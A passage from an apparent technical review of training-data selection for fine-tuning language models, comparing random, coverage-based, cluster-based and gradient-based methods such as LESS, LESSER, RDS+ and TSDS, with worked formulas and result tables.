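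The type-token ratio fails because it is calculated for each example and then averaged, so one richly worded text repeated 10,000 times would score well. The variety of words across the whole set may be more useful. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Macro to Micro*, found that performance rose with the diversity of instructions but correlated more strongly with the diversity of tokens in the answers.

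### Coverage as an explanation for random selection

Pandia and colleagues used coverage to explain why random selection so often matches or beats difficulty scores. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B and OLMo 2 7B on three sets of multiple-choice questions (Social IQa, CommonsenseQA and CosmosQA). In each set, fine-tuning on all the data raised accuracy by roughly ten points or more. They then used each of the five difficulty scores defined earlier to select between 1% and 75% of each set, and compared the results with random selection.

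No score was best on all three datasets. Variability did well on Social IQa, and variance of gradients was the best score on the other two, with both models. Random selection was competitive in every case and often best. In an earlier version of the paper, Pandia and colleagues made the stronger claim that difficulty scores "always fall behind random selection".

To measure coverage, they passed each example through the model before fine-tuning and took the last layer's internal vector at the final token. The k-means algorithm then sorted these vectors into clusters by repeatedly assigning each to the nearest centre and moving each centre to the average of its members. Let $P(j)$ be the share of the pool in cluster $j$, $Q(j)$ the share of the subset in that cluster, and $M$ the average of $P$ and $Q$. The Jensen-Shannon divergence between pool and subset is

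$$\mathrm{JSD}(P, Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_j P(j) \ln\frac{P(j)}{M(j)} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_j Q(j) \ln\frac{Q(j)}{M(j)}$$

The measure is zero when the subset has exactly the same proportions as the pool. Pandia and colleagues averaged it over ten random seeds and many different cluster counts.

The pool of 90% arithmetic and 10% letters has one cluster for each. If a subset is split evenly between them, $M$ is 0.7 for arithmetic and 0.3 for letters. The first sum is $0.9\ln(0.9/0.7) + 0.1\ln(0.1/0.3) = 0.116$, the second is $0.5\ln(0.5/0.7) + 0.5\ln(0.5/0.3) = 0.087$, and half their total is 0.10. The table compares this subset with two others and also lists the partition entropy, which is highest for an even split.

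| Subset | Arithmetic | Letters | Divergence from pool | Partition entropy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Copy of the pool's proportions | 90% | 10% | 0 | 0.33 |
| Even split | 50% | 50% | 0.10 | 0.69 |
| Arithmetic only | 100% | 0% | 0.04 | 0 |

This divergence rates a subset with no letters as covering the pool better than an even split does. It therefore favors representative sets and can penalize diverse ones.

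Random selection had the lowest average divergence from the pool on every dataset with both models, as expected from a uniform draw. Subsets that resembled the pool more closely tended to produce more accurate models. Across selection methods and budgets, the rank correlation between divergence and accuracy ranged from −0.71, for Llama on CommonsenseQA, to −0.90, for OLMo on Social IQa.

The size of the subset probably accounts for part of this correlation, because each figure combines all budgets. A large subset can't differ much from its pool. If a pool is half arithmetic and half letters, a 10% subset could be all arithmetic, with a divergence of 0.22, while a 75% subset could be at most two-thirds arithmetic, with a divergence of 0.014. Larger subsets also tend to give higher accuracy, so divergence and accuracy would be correlated even if coverage had no effect. Correlations within each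 budget would be more convincing.

### Choosing one example from each cluster

Pandia and colleagues also tested selecting for coverage by dividing the pool into as many clusters as the budget has examples, then drawing one example at random from each. This takes one pass of the model over the pool, the same as computing perplexity. On the three question sets, the method did about as well as random selection and usually better than the difficulty scores.

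They then tried it with OLMo 2 7B on 50,000 examples sampled from Tülu 3, which covers many subjects. In the table, "best difficulty score" is the highest result in each column among the four difficulty scores they tested here. This makes the comparison favour difficulty, because nobody would know in advance which score to use.

| Test and rule | 1% | 5% | 10% | 15% | 25% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
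| **MMLU** (all data: 62.2) | | | | | |
| Random | 60.9 | 61.2 | 61.6 | 61.9 | 61.7 |
| Best difficulty score | 61.7 | 61.8 | 61.8 | 61.6 | 62.1 |
| One per cluster | 61.6 | 62.6 | 62.7 | 62.1 | 62.6 |
| **BBH** (all data: 48.5) | | | | | |
| Random | 47.4 | 48.8 | 48.5 | 49.6 | 48.2 |
| Best difficulty score | 45.7 | 49.7 | 49.4 | 49.0 | 48.3 |
| One per cluster | 48.6 | 48.8 | 49.6 | 48.9 | 48.4 |
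| **HumanEval** (all data: 45.9) | | | | | |
| Random | 30.8 | 36.5 | 31.1 | 36.4 | 37.5 |
| Best difficulty score | 30.5 | 33.6 | 33.1 | 32.6 | 32.3 |
| One per cluster | 30.5 | 31.8 | 34.9 | 39.6 | 40.2 |

The cluster rule came first in 10 of the 15 columns. Its margins on MMLU and BBH were mostly about a point or less. On HumanEval, it was level with random selection at 1%, almost five points behind at 5%, and about three points ahead from 10% upwards. Random selection's score fell by more than five points between 5% and 10%, so differences of this size on HumanEval may be noise. The clearest failures came from selecting by difficulty score at 1%, where the subset has only 500 examples. Training on the highest-perplexity examples gave 11.5 on BBH and 6.5 on HumanEval, compared with 47.4 and 30.8 for random selection.

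The cluster rule's success on Tülu 3 doesn't confirm the earlier explanation, because the rule doesn't aim for low divergence. It gives a cluster of 1,000 examples the same weight as a cluster of ten, which makes the set more diverse and less representative. The effect is partial, since k-means tends to place more clusters where examples are dense. Pandia and colleagues attribute the rule's lead over random selection to balance, arguing that a random draw from such a mixed pool seldom balances the domains. Yet they credit random selection's strength to copying the pool's proportions, which the cluster rule evens out.

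The results from Yang and colleagues also count against representativeness as a general explanation. Facility location scores sets by how well they represent the whole pool, and the correlation between that score and performance fell almost to zero on Qwen. The best rule there repeatedly adds the example farthest from those already chosen, which heavily over-represents unusual examples.

Another experiment by Pandia and colleagues suggests that difficulty scores have problems besides poor coverage. They kept the clusters but took the highest-perplexity example from each instead of a random one. This brought no clear gain and lowered accuracy at small budgets. Both versions took one example from every cluster, so something other than cluster coverage must have caused the drop.

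### Errors in the pool

Random selection could plausibly beat difficulty scores because it doesn't concentrate wrong answers, even if coverage made no difference. The hardest examples in a pool often have wrong answers. If 5% of a pool's answers are wrong and all of them fall in the hardest 10%, half the answers in that 10% are wrong, compared with about 5% in a random sample of the same size. Pandia and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is correlational and leave the cause to later work.

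A representative set also contains the pool's errors. If 40% of the pool's answers are wrong, a set with zero divergence from the pool can also have 40% wrong answers. Selecting for diversity may make this worse, because garbled or mislabelled examples often look unusual. Cui and colleagues warn that rare or noisy examples can have high coverage gains, so they weight examples by quality. Yang and colleagues removed texts shorter than 256 tokens before their experiments, after noticing that short examples were often both low in quality and far from the rest.

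*Diversify and Conquer* (2024) describes a method that selects examples from clusters over several rounds. After each round, it reassesses every cluster and draws less from those that appear to hold poor data. This can remove a low-quality source if its examples fall into the same cluster. It will do little about wrong answers scattered among good ones, since an arithmetic problem with a wrong answer falls into the same cluster as one with a right answer.

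## Relevance to a target task

A developer can judge quality, difficulty and coverage without a particular use in mind, but can judge relevance only against a target. In targeted selection, the query set provides that target. The developer turns every query and every example in the pool into a vector, measures how similar each query is to each example, and builds the training set from the closest examples. With 8 queries and a pool of 200,000 examples, the developer computes 1.6 million similarities.

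Query sets are often tiny because they usually consist of the few worked examples that come with a benchmark. Ivison and colleagues had nine examples for TyDiQA, one per language, and 81 for BBH, three for each of its 27 kinds of problem. Fine-tuning directly on the queries would be simpler, but performance fell sharply when Xia, Malladi and colleagues (2024) tried this in *LESS*.

A targeted rule combines a way to represent examples with an algorithm that uses the similarities between representations to choose a subset. Nayak and colleagues point out that earlier papers often changed both at once, which makes it hard to tell which part improved the results. The representations below are listed roughly in order of increasing compute.

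### Shared words

BM25, a standard formula from search engines, scores an example by the words it shares with the query. For a query $q$ and an example $d$,

$$\mathrm{BM25}(q, d) = \sum_{w \in q} \mathrm{IDF}(w)\, \frac{f(w, d)\,(k_1 + 1)}{f(w, d) + k_1\left(1 - b + b\,|d| / \bar{L}\right)}$$

Here $f(w,d)$ is how many times the word $w$ occurs in the example, $|d|$ is the example's length and $\bar{L}$ is the average length in the pool. $\mathrm{IDF}(w)$ is larger for rarer words, so "subtract" counts for more than "the". The constants $k_1$ and $b$ control how much repetition and length matter. With $k_1 = 1.2$ and an example of average length, a word that occurs once adds its IDF, and one that occurs three times adds 1.57 times its IDF. A word never adds more than 2.2 times its IDF, however often it occurs.

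BM25 needs no neural network, but shared words are a poor indicator of shared skills. For a query about when to leave for a 9:40 train, it would probably rank a passage on the history of railway stations above a question about getting to a film on time, even though the film question needs the same subtraction. In a real example from Xia and colleagues, the query was a Bengali question with a passage containing the answer, and BM25's top match was a Bengali fill-in-the-blank exercise.

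### Sentence embeddings and hidden states

An embedding model is a network trained to give texts with similar meanings similar vectors. Selection rules usually compare two vectors $a$ and $b$ by their cosine similarity, $a \cdot b / (\lVert a \rVert \lVert b \rVert)$, which depends only on their directions. Ivison and colleagues tested two embedding models, the small GTR-base and the much larger NV-Embed-v2. With each model, they chose 10,000 examples from a pool of 200,000 for each of seven tests, then fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on each set. The average score was 42.1 with GTR-base and 42.7 with NV-Embed-v2, about the same as the 42.2 for balanced random selection.

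RDS+ takes its vectors from a language model, usually the one the developer plans to train. At each token, the model computes a hidden state, a list of numbers from which it predicts the next token. RDS+ averages the last layer's hidden states $h_i$ over all $L$ tokens of the instruction and answer, giving later tokens more weight:

$$\phi = \sum_{i=1}^{L} w_i h_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{i}{1 + 2 + \dots + L}$$

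For a text of four tokens, the weights are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. Giving later tokens more weight makes sense because each hidden state depends only on its own token and those before it, so only the last one reflects the whole text. In a text of 100 tokens, the second half gets about 75% of the weight.

In the same experiment, RDS+ averaged 46.4. Weighting all tokens equally gave 45.8, and using only the final token gave 45.4. Using only the answer lowered the average further, to 45.1, and using only the instruction lowered it to 43.2. It is surprising that the instruction alone did worse than the answer alone, since many answers are just a letter or a short phrase.

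The model that selects the data can differ from the model being trained. Ivison and colleagues paired eight selecting models with eight trained ones, and the average result for each selecting model ranged only from 60.5 to 63.0. Selecting with a 1.5-billion-parameter model gave an average of 61.9, compared with 62.4 for a 70-billion-parameter model. RDS+ therefore seems to find generally suitable text rather than examples that a particular model needs.

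### What a gradient adds

None of these similarities measures what training on an example would do. Gradients give an estimate. Suppose a model with parameters $\theta$ takes one step of ordinary gradient descent on a candidate example $p$, with learning rate $\eta$. The parameters change by

$$\Delta\theta = -\eta\, \nabla \ell(\theta; p)$$

For a small change, the loss on a query $q$ changes by approximately its own gradient times $\Delta\theta$:

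$$\ell(\theta + \Delta\theta; q) - \ell(\theta; q) \approx \nabla\ell(\theta; q) \cdot \Delta\theta = -\eta\, \nabla\ell(\theta; q) \cdot \nabla\ell(\theta; p)$$

Training on $p$ should reduce the loss on $q$ if the inner product of the two gradients is positive, and increase it if the inner product is negative.

Suppose a model has only two parameters, the query's gradient is (1, 0), and there are two candidates:

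| Candidate gradient | Inner product with query | Cosine with query | Predicted fall in loss at $\eta = 0.1$ |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| (0.5, 0) | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.05 |
| (3, 4) | 3.0 | 0.6 | 0.30 |

The inner product is larger for (3, 4), which is ten times as long as the other gradient, while the cosine is larger for (0.5, 0), which points in exactly the right direction. According to the formula, the inner product is the right measure for a single step at a fixed learning rate. But a step along (3, 4) mostly changes the second parameter, which doesn't help with this query, so (0.5, 0) would reduce the loss more if both steps had the same length.

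In language models, the inner product also tends to favour examples with short answers. An example's gradient is the average of its answer tokens' gradients, which partly cancel in a long answer, so short answers tend to have larger gradients. Xia and colleagues found that this bias was strong and made the trained model markedly worse, so they used the cosine instead.

Computing a gradient requires a backward pass as well as a forward pass. Ivison and colleagues estimate that, together, the two passes take about three times as much computation as the forward pass alone.

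### LESS

LESS turns the one-step estimate into a method for choosing data for a full fine-tuning run. The first obstacle is that gradients change as the model trains, so the right examples depend on a model that the developer can only get by training on them. Xia and colleagues get around this with a warm-up, in which they fine-tune the model on a random 5% of the pool for four epochs and save a checkpoint after each one.

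Storing a full gradient for every example would take too much space, so LESS uses LoRA for the warm-up and computes gradients only for the weights LoRA adds. For Llama-2-7B, this cuts each gradient to under 2% of its full size.

The derivation above also assumes plain gradient descent, while developers usually fine-tune with an optimizer called Adam. Adam keeps a running average $m$ of past gradients and a running average $v$ of their squares, and uses them to rescale each parameter's step. With $g_p$ as the candidate's gradient at training step $t$, LESS replaces it with the step Adam would take:

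$$\Gamma_p = \frac{m'}{\sqrt{v' + \epsilon}}, \qquad m' = \frac{\beta_1 m + (1 - \beta_1)\, g_p}{1 - \beta_1^t}, \qquad v' = \frac{\beta_2 v + (1 - \beta_2)\, g_p^2}{1 - \beta_2^t}$$

The constants $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ set how slowly the averages change, $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero, and $m$ and $v$ come from the warm-up. Because Adam divides by the typical gradient size, parameters with gradients around 10 and around 0.1 move by similar amounts. The query keeps its plain gradient, because the model doesn't train on it.

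Even a LoRA gradient has over 100 million numbers. LESS compresses it to 8,192 numbers by multiplying it by a matrix of random +1s and −1s. Random projections like this roughly preserve angles, with a typical cosine error of about $1/\sqrt{8192}$, or 0.01. The compressed gradients for a pool of 270,000 examples take up 17.7 gigabytes, and developers can reuse them for any new target.

The final score adds up the cosines at the four checkpoints $\theta_1, \dots, \theta_4$, weighting each by the average learning rate $\bar\eta_i$ in that epoch:

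$$\mathrm{Inf}(p, q) = \sum_{i=1}^{4} \bar\eta_i\, \cos\bigl(\nabla\ell(\theta_i; q),\ \Gamma_p(\theta_i)\bigr)$$

Xia and colleagues selected 5% of this pool for each of three tests and fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on each selection. In the table, DSIR matches the frequencies of words and short phrases, and RDS uses the hidden state of the final token.

| Test | Random | BM25 | DSIR | RDS | LESS | Whole pool |
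|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| MMLU | 46.5 | 47.6 | 46.1 | 45.0 | 50.2 | 51.6 |
| TyDiQA | 52.7 | 52.7 | 44.5 | 46.8 | 56.2 | 54.0 |
| BBH | 38.9 | 39.8 | 36.8 | 36.7 | 41.5 | 43.2 |

LESS beat random selection on all three tests, and did so again with Llama-2-13B and Mistral-7B. The margins across the nine comparisons ranged from 0.6 to 3.7 points. In five of the nine, training on the LESS selection also beat training on the whole pool. For the Bengali query, the top match LESS found was an English question with a passage containing the answer, so it matched the kind of task rather than the language.

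The warm-up seems essential. The average over the three tests was 49.3 with the warm-up and 46.2 with gradients from the original pretrained model, which is about the same as random selection (46.0). But the version without a warm-up also had no Adam correction, because $m$ and $v$ come from the warm-up, so some of the difference may come from the missing correction. Using one checkpoint instead of four gave an average of 47.8.

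Hidden states did worse than random selection here, but Ivison and colleagues found that RDS+, which also uses hidden states, beat LESS by an average of 46.4 to 44.2. RDS+ takes a weighted average of the hidden states, but that can't explain the reversal, because their final-token version also beat LESS. They also used a different pool and selection algorithm, and trained all of the model's weights. About four fifths of RDS+'s average lead comes from HumanEval, where it scored 31.8 and LESS scored 19.6. On the three tests in the table above, LESS was five points ahead on TyDiQA and within a point of RDS+ on the other two.

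### LESSER

The main drawback of LESS is the amount of computation it requires. Computing the gradients for 270,000 examples took 48 hours on one A100 graphics processor, while choosing the examples afterwards took less than a minute. *LESSER* (Zhang, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reduces this computation by using only the gradient of the model's output layer.

The output layer is a matrix $W$ that turns the hidden state $h_t$ into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns those scores into probabilities. If $e_{y_t}$ is a vector with a 1 for the correct token and 0 elsewhere, the derivative of the loss with respect to the scores is the predicted probabilities minus $e_{y_t}$. Since the scores are $W h_t$, the gradient with respect to $W$ is

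$$g_p = \sum_t \bigl(\operatorname{softmax}(W h_t) - e_{y_t}\bigr)\, h_t^\top$$

A forward pass produces the probabilities and hidden states, so LESSER needs no backward pass. It also skips the warm-up and uses only the original pretrained model.

For one token from each of two examples, with prediction errors $a$ and $b$ and hidden states $h$ and $k$, the inner product of the two gradients is $(a \cdot b)(h \cdot k)$. It is large when the model is in a similar state and makes a similar mistake on both tokens. Suppose the vocabulary has three words and the model gives them probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. If the second word is correct, the error is (0.7, −0.8, 0.1). For a query token with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the error is (0.6, −0.7, 0.1) if the second word is correct and (0.6, 0.3, −0.9) if the third is. The inner products of the first token's error with these two errors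 are 0.99 and 0.09, a difference that comparing only hidden states would miss.

On a pool of 197,196 examples, LESSER extracted its vectors with 9.7 times less computation than LESS. The estimated time on one A100 fell from 56 hours to 3.2. Much of that speedup comes from using one checkpoint instead of four, but LESSER was still 4.4 times faster than LESS with a single checkpoint.

Zhang and colleagues compared LESS and LESSER on five tests with four models and three budgets. The average absolute difference in score was 1.3 points between LESS and LESSER, and 2.6 between LESSER and random selection. On Llama-2-7B, LESS did better on TyDiQA and BBH, LESSER did better on HumanEval, and they nearly tied on the other two tests. The comparison doesn't isolate how much information the output layer loses, because LESS also has the warm-up, the Adam correction and three extra checkpoints.

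The similar scores are surprising because the two methods choose very different examples. The median rank correlation between their full rankings was 0.52. When each method selected 5,000 examples on Llama-2-7B, the two selections shared about 360, compared with about 130 expected by chance.

Zhang and colleagues then compared the combined gradients of batches of 128 examples. They first subtracted the pool's average gradient direction, which makes even random batches similar. The median cosine between a LESSER batch and a LESS batch was 0.29, compared with 0.53 between two batches from the same LESS selection and 0.03 between an RDS+ batch and a LESS batch.

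Two selections with no examples in common can produce similar updates, because differences between the gradients within each selection cancel when averaged. For example, the gradients (1, 1) and (1, −1) average to (1, 0), and so do (1, 2) and (1, −2). This helps explain why LESSER gets results similar to LESS. It doesn't explain why either method works, because RDS+ was also competitive on several of the tests even though its batches barely aligned with those of LESS.

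### From similarities to a subset

Suppose the similarities between two queries and the five most relevant examples in a pool are as follows, and the budget is two.

| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Query 1 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Query 2 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.50 |

Doubly greedy selection, which Xia and colleagues used, scores each example by its highest similarity to any query and takes the examples with the highest scores. It chooses A and B, and no example for query 2. This can leave out good matches, because the scale of similarity can vary between queries, so 0.65 for one query is not always a worse match than 0.85 for another. Ivison and colleagues found that even the best matches for AlpacaEval prompts had consistently lower similarities than those for GSM8K problems.

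Round-robin selection goes through the queries in turn, giving each its most similar remaining example, until the budget runs out. Here it chooses A for query 1 and D for query 2. With 8 queries and a budget of 10,000, each query gets 1,250 examples. A badly chosen query also gets its full share, even if the pool has nothing similar to it.

Liu, Karbasi and Rekatsinas (2024), in *TSDS*, treat selection as an optimal transport problem, which asks for the cheapest way to move one distribution onto another. Each of $M$ queries starts with $1/M$ of the total probability and distributes it among the $N$ examples in the pool. Moving probability costs more the farther the example is from the query. Let $\gamma_{ij}$ be the amount that moves from query $i$ to example $j$, and $d_{ij}$ the distance between them. The objective is

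$$\min_{\gamma \ge 0}\ (1 - \alpha)\, G(\gamma) + \frac{\alpha}{C} \sum_{i,j} d_{ij}\, \gamma_{ij}, \qquad \text{with } \sum_{j} \gamma_{ij} = \frac{1}{M} \text{ for every query } i$$

where $C$ is a scaling constant and $G$ penalizes uneven distributions. Without $G$, each query would send everything to its nearest example. If $G$ measures the largest departure from an even spread over the whole pool, the best solution is simple: each query divides its probability equally among its $K$ nearest neighbours. A smaller $\alpha$ puts more weight on diversity and makes $K$ larger.

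With $K = 3$, query 1 gives a probability of 1/6 each to A, B and C, and query 2 gives 1/6 each to C, D and E. C has a total of 1/3 because it is close to both queries. TSDS draws training examples at random with these probabilities.

This version, called KNN-Uniform, counts near-copies as separate examples. If 100 of a query's neighbours are copies of one text, that text gets 100 times the probability of any other neighbour. A second version, KNN-KDE, estimates how crowded the pool is around each example and gives less weight to examples in crowded areas. If A and B are copies of each other, each counts as half an example. If each query's neighbourhood holds two examples by this adjusted count, query 1 gives 1/8 each to A and B and 1/4 to C, while query 2 gives 1/4 each to C and D.

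Liu and colleagues tested KNN-KDE with gradients from the LESS procedure on the same kind of 270,000-example pool. The table shows the results for a 1% budget.

| Model and test | No fine-tuning | Random | LESS | TSDS | Whole pool |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama-2-7B, TyDiQA | 40.6 | 47.8 | 54.0 | 55.4 | 52.7 |
| Llama-2-7B, MMLU | 45.7 | 45.9 | 48.3 | 47.9 | 51.4 |
| Llama-2-7B, BBH | 39.1 | 38.2 | 40.2 | 42.0 | 41.4 |
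| Mistral-7B, TyDiQA | 49.6 | 57.8 | 59.0 | 63.6 | 44.7 |
| Mistral-7B, MMLU | 62.4 | 59.4 | 61.1 | 60.5 | 58.9 |
| Mistral-7B, BBH | 56.5 | 53.7 | 53.7 | 56.3 | 48.0 |

TSDS beat LESS by about 1.6 points on average. Some of this may come from training on more data, because TSDS drew a new sample in each of the four epochs, while LESS repeated the same examples. The model trained with TSDS could therefore train on up to four times as many different examples. The first column matters more for deciding whether to fine-tune at all. On MMLU and BBH, every version of Mistral-7B scored lower after fine-tuning, so the selection rules only reduced the drop in score.

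Nayak and colleagues add an algorithm based on unbalanced optimal transport. It solves the transport problem numerically and selects the examples that receive the most probability. Ordinary optimal transport fixes how much probability each example in the pool must receive, even irrelevant ones. The unbalanced version replaces that requirement with a small penalty, so it can leave irrelevant examples out. In their controlled comparison, the best algorithm depended on the budget and the pool.

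### Metagradient descent

All of these algorithms fix the similarities before the main training run begins. Metagradient descent instead changes the training set repeatedly and measures the effect on the final model. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025) applied it to the pool of 270,679 examples that Xia and colleagues used.

The method gives each example a count, which is the number of copies in the training set. It starts from a random set and trains a model on it. At one late step of training, it adds every example in the pool to the loss with a weight of zero, then works out how the final loss on the target samples would change if that weight rose slightly. The result is a gradient $\mathbf{g}$ with one entry per example. The counts $\mathbf{c}$ then change by at most one:

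$$\mathbf{c} \leftarrow \max\bigl(\mathbf{c} - \operatorname{sign}(\mathbf{g}) \odot \mathbf{m},\ 0\bigr)$$

The vector $\mathbf{m}$ of random 0s and 1s determines which counts may change in this round, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. Suppose three examples have counts of 2, 0 and 1, and their gradients have signs +, − and −. If only the first two counts may change, the new counts are 1, 1 and 1. The method then trains again on the new set and repeats the process. Strictly speaking, this is a form of reweighting, because some examples can appear several times.

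The gradient, unlike a fixed similarity, depends on what the training set already contains. In the earlier toy case, C was useless alone but useful with B. A random starting set will often contain something like B, so C looks useful from the start.

Differentiating through a whole training run normally requires storing every intermediate state of the model. Engstrom and colleagues store only some states and recompute the rest. For a run of 1,024 steps, one setting of their procedure stores about 20 states and takes as much computation as six training runs. The method repeats this for every update of the counts. They also had to adjust the optimizer's settings, because differentiating through standard training often gave infinite or useless gradients.

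They fine-tuned Gemma-2B, a model of 2 billion parameters, on the resulting sets:

| Test | Whole pool | LESS | Metagradient descent |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| BBH | 35.2 | 35.2 | 36.7 |
| MMLU | 41.2 | 41.8 | 42.5 |

The gains over LESS are small for a method that needs so much compute. On BBH, the 1.5-point gain is about 14 of the 920 questions. The comparison may also have put LESS at a disadvantage, since it used a variant of LESS that selects data with a different model from the one being trained. It also has no random baseline.

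Overfitting is a serious risk, because the method adjusts 270,679 counts to reduce the loss on only 57 samples for MMLU and 23 for BBH. Engstrom and colleagues tried to limit it by using only some of the target samples in each round and holding others out for validation. Even so, the gap between target loss and validation loss widened over the rounds. With only 46 validation samples for BBH, they couldn't choose reliably between rounds on validation loss alone. They took the three rounds with the lowest validation loss, then picked the one with the highest accuracy on all the available samples, including those the method had already optimized for.

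## Whether closeness to the target predicts results

Targeted selection assumes that training on examples close to the queries improves results on the target task. A targeted rule can also beat random selection for other reasons, such as happening to choose longer answers, so a good score doesn't confirm the assumption. Nayak and colleagues tested it more directly by training models on examples at every distance from the queries. They also varied the representation and the selection algorithm separately.

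### Training on each tenth of the pool

Nayak and colleagues compared three representations (LESS gradients, RDS+ hidden states and GTR-base embeddings) on a pool of about 198,000 examples sampled from Tülu 2. The five target tasks were BBH, GSM8K, HumanEval, TyDiQA and MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. For each representation, they used round-robin selection to order the whole pool from the closest examples to the farthest. They then split this order into tenths, fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on the first 500 examples of each tenth, and measured query loss and test score.

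Only LESS distance predicted query loss consistently. The closest tenth by LESS gave the lowest loss on all five tasks, and loss rose with distance. With the other two representations, RDS+ and embeddings, the rank correlation between distance and loss was weak or inconsistent. The farthest tenth gave the lowest loss on BBH with RDS+ and on MMLU-Pro with embeddings.

Zhang and colleagues repeated this test with four models when they developed LESSER. The average rank correlation between distance and query loss was 0.89 for LESS, 0.71 for LESSER and 0.06 for RDS+. A correlation of 1 means that loss rises from each tenth to the next. They used the same pool and tasks, so their test confirms the result for other models but not for other data.

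LESS has two advantages in this test. First, it estimates how a small training step affects query loss, and training on 500 examples takes only about eight updates. In longer runs of 80 updates, Zhang and colleagues found that models trained on LESS selections typically achieved 82% of their largest fall in query loss within the first ten updates, compared with 35% for random selections. Second, the same queries guide the selection and measure the loss, so a low query loss could partly reflect overfitting to a few queries, such as the eight for GSM8K.

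Test scores gave a less clear result. With LESS, scores fell as distance grew on four of the five tasks. But the closest tenth chosen with embeddings scored higher than the closest tenth chosen with LESS on four of the five, despite a much higher query loss. Both can be true because the correlation between distance and score only compares subsets chosen with the same representation. Suppose scores fall steadily from 40 to 31 across successive LESS tenths, but vary between 41 and 43 in no particular order across embedding tenths. LESS distance would then predict the score perfectly, but choosing data with embeddings would still give higher scores.

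Nayak and colleagues also divided the closest tenth into ten smaller groups. LESS distance still predicted query loss across these groups, but test scores differed little. LESS can therefore rule out poor regions of the pool, but it is much less useful for choosing among examples that are already close.

### How loss and test score come apart

Query loss depends on every token of a reference answer, while a test often checks only the final result. Suppose a worked solution has 40 tokens of working and one token for the final number. Fine-tuning teaches the model the reference's style, which lowers the loss on each token of working from 0.8 to 0.5, but it also raises the loss on the number from 0.3 to 1.0. The average loss falls from 0.79 to 0.51, even though the probability of the right number, given the reference working, drops from 74% to 37%.

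The opposite can happen in multiple-choice tests. *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (2025) describes pretrained models whose accuracy kept improving after their validation loss had begun to rise. This is possible because accuracy depends only on which option has the lowest loss. If the loss on the correct option rises from 2.0 to 2.5 while the loss on the best wrong option rises from 1.8 to 3.0, the model switches from a wrong answer to the right one.

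When a test requires a written answer, the model also has to continue from its own tokens instead of the correct ones, so an early mistake can spoil the rest.

Answer format can matter more than either effect. Nayak and colleagues tested models on MMLU-Pro without worked examples in the prompt. Zhang and colleagues found that many fine-tuned models failed to answer in the expected format under this setup, so scores depended mainly on format. They retrained the models and tested them with five worked examples in the prompt. LESS, LESSER, RDS+ and random selection then scored within 1.3 points of one another on every model at budgets of 5,000 and 10,000. The clear lead that Nayak and colleagues reported for LESS on MMLU-Pro is therefore weak evidence that LESS selected data with more useful knowledge or reasoning.

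Evidence from other settings is mixed. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026), in *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, compared 224 fine-tuning runs on four business tasks. When the model, dataset and fine-tuning method were fixed, runs with lower loss tended to get higher quality grades from a judge model (rank correlations between −0.38 and −0.88). But these runs varied the learning rate and batch size, not the choice of examples. The training answers had also been revised until they passed the task's own evaluation, which should make loss and quality agree unusually well. Across nine untuned models from two families, the correlation was only −0.35.

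*EvoLM* (2025) reports near-zero correlations between validation perplexity and accuracy in post-trained models. By contrast, in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026), a single curve related validation loss to downstream results across pretraining runs with different data strategies and model sizes. For tasks such as GSM8K, however, the downstream result was itself a loss on the reference answer, so the curve doesn't show that validation loss predicts how many problems a model solves. *Unleashing the Power of Data Tsunami* (2024), a survey of data selection, cites evidence that the relationship has to be modelled separately for each task and each model.

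One response is to select for the score itself. Code either passes its tests or fails, so the score has no useful gradient. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *NICE*, use the policy gradient, which estimates how a small change to the model would affect its average score. For an instruction $x$, a sampled answer $\hat y$ and its score $R(\hat y)$,

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[R(\hat y)] = \mathbb{E}\bigl[R(\hat y)\, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(\hat y \mid x)\bigr]$$

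If a program scores 1 when it passes and 0 when it fails, only the passing samples contribute. The method then selects training examples that push the model towards answers like the passing ones. Wang and colleagues report better results than selection by loss. Their method also works without reference answers when the score doesn't require them.

### Budgets from 500 to 10,000

Nayak and colleagues next compared the representations at budgets of 500, 1,000, 2,500, 5,000 and 10,000 examples, using round-robin selection throughout. They trained three models with different seeds for each setting. For random selection, they drew three subsets and trained one model on each.

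LESS gave the lowest query loss on every task, while RDS+ and embeddings sometimes gave a higher loss than random selection. LESS also had the best test scores on BBH, TyDiQA and MMLU-Pro, and RDS+ had the best on GSM8K. The table gives some of the Llama-2-7B scores. The MMLU-Pro scores come from a retest by Zhang and colleagues, who compiled the rest from the released results.

| Test | LESS, 1,000 | RDS+, 1,000 | Random, 1,000 | LESS, 10,000 | RDS+, 10,000 | Random, 10,000 |
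|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| TyDiQA | 54.6 | 46.2 | 49.4 | 53.6 | 50.7 | 52.1 |
| GSM8K | 19.2 | 22.2 | 15.0 | 22.6 | 24.2 | 17.3 |
| HumanEval | 25.0 | 27.7 | 26.4 | 26.6 | 29.7 | 30.6 |
| BBH | 40.5 | 40.3 | 39.1 | 43.1 | 42.7 | 41.5 |
| MMLU-Pro | 19.2 | 19.6 | 16.3 | 21.0 | 20.7 | 20.7 |

LESS's average lead over random selection shrank from 2.5 points at 1,000 examples to 0.9 at 10,000, but on GSM8K it grew from 4.2 points to 5.3. The averages also depend on which random subsets were drawn. When Zhang and colleagues drew new ones for Llama-3.2-3B, the random scores changed by up to 3 points, while retraining on the same LESS selections changed scores by at most 0.9.

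The strong results for LESS are hard to reconcile with the earlier success of embeddings. With a budget of 500, round-robin should select the same examples as the first 500 in the closest tenth. Either LESS has an advantage mainly at larger budgets, or differences between training runs explain some of the conflict.

LESS also selected shorter examples than RDS+ and embeddings did. Nayak and colleagues suspect that longer examples helped those two representations at larger budgets. If so, part of the apparent effect of relevance is due to length.

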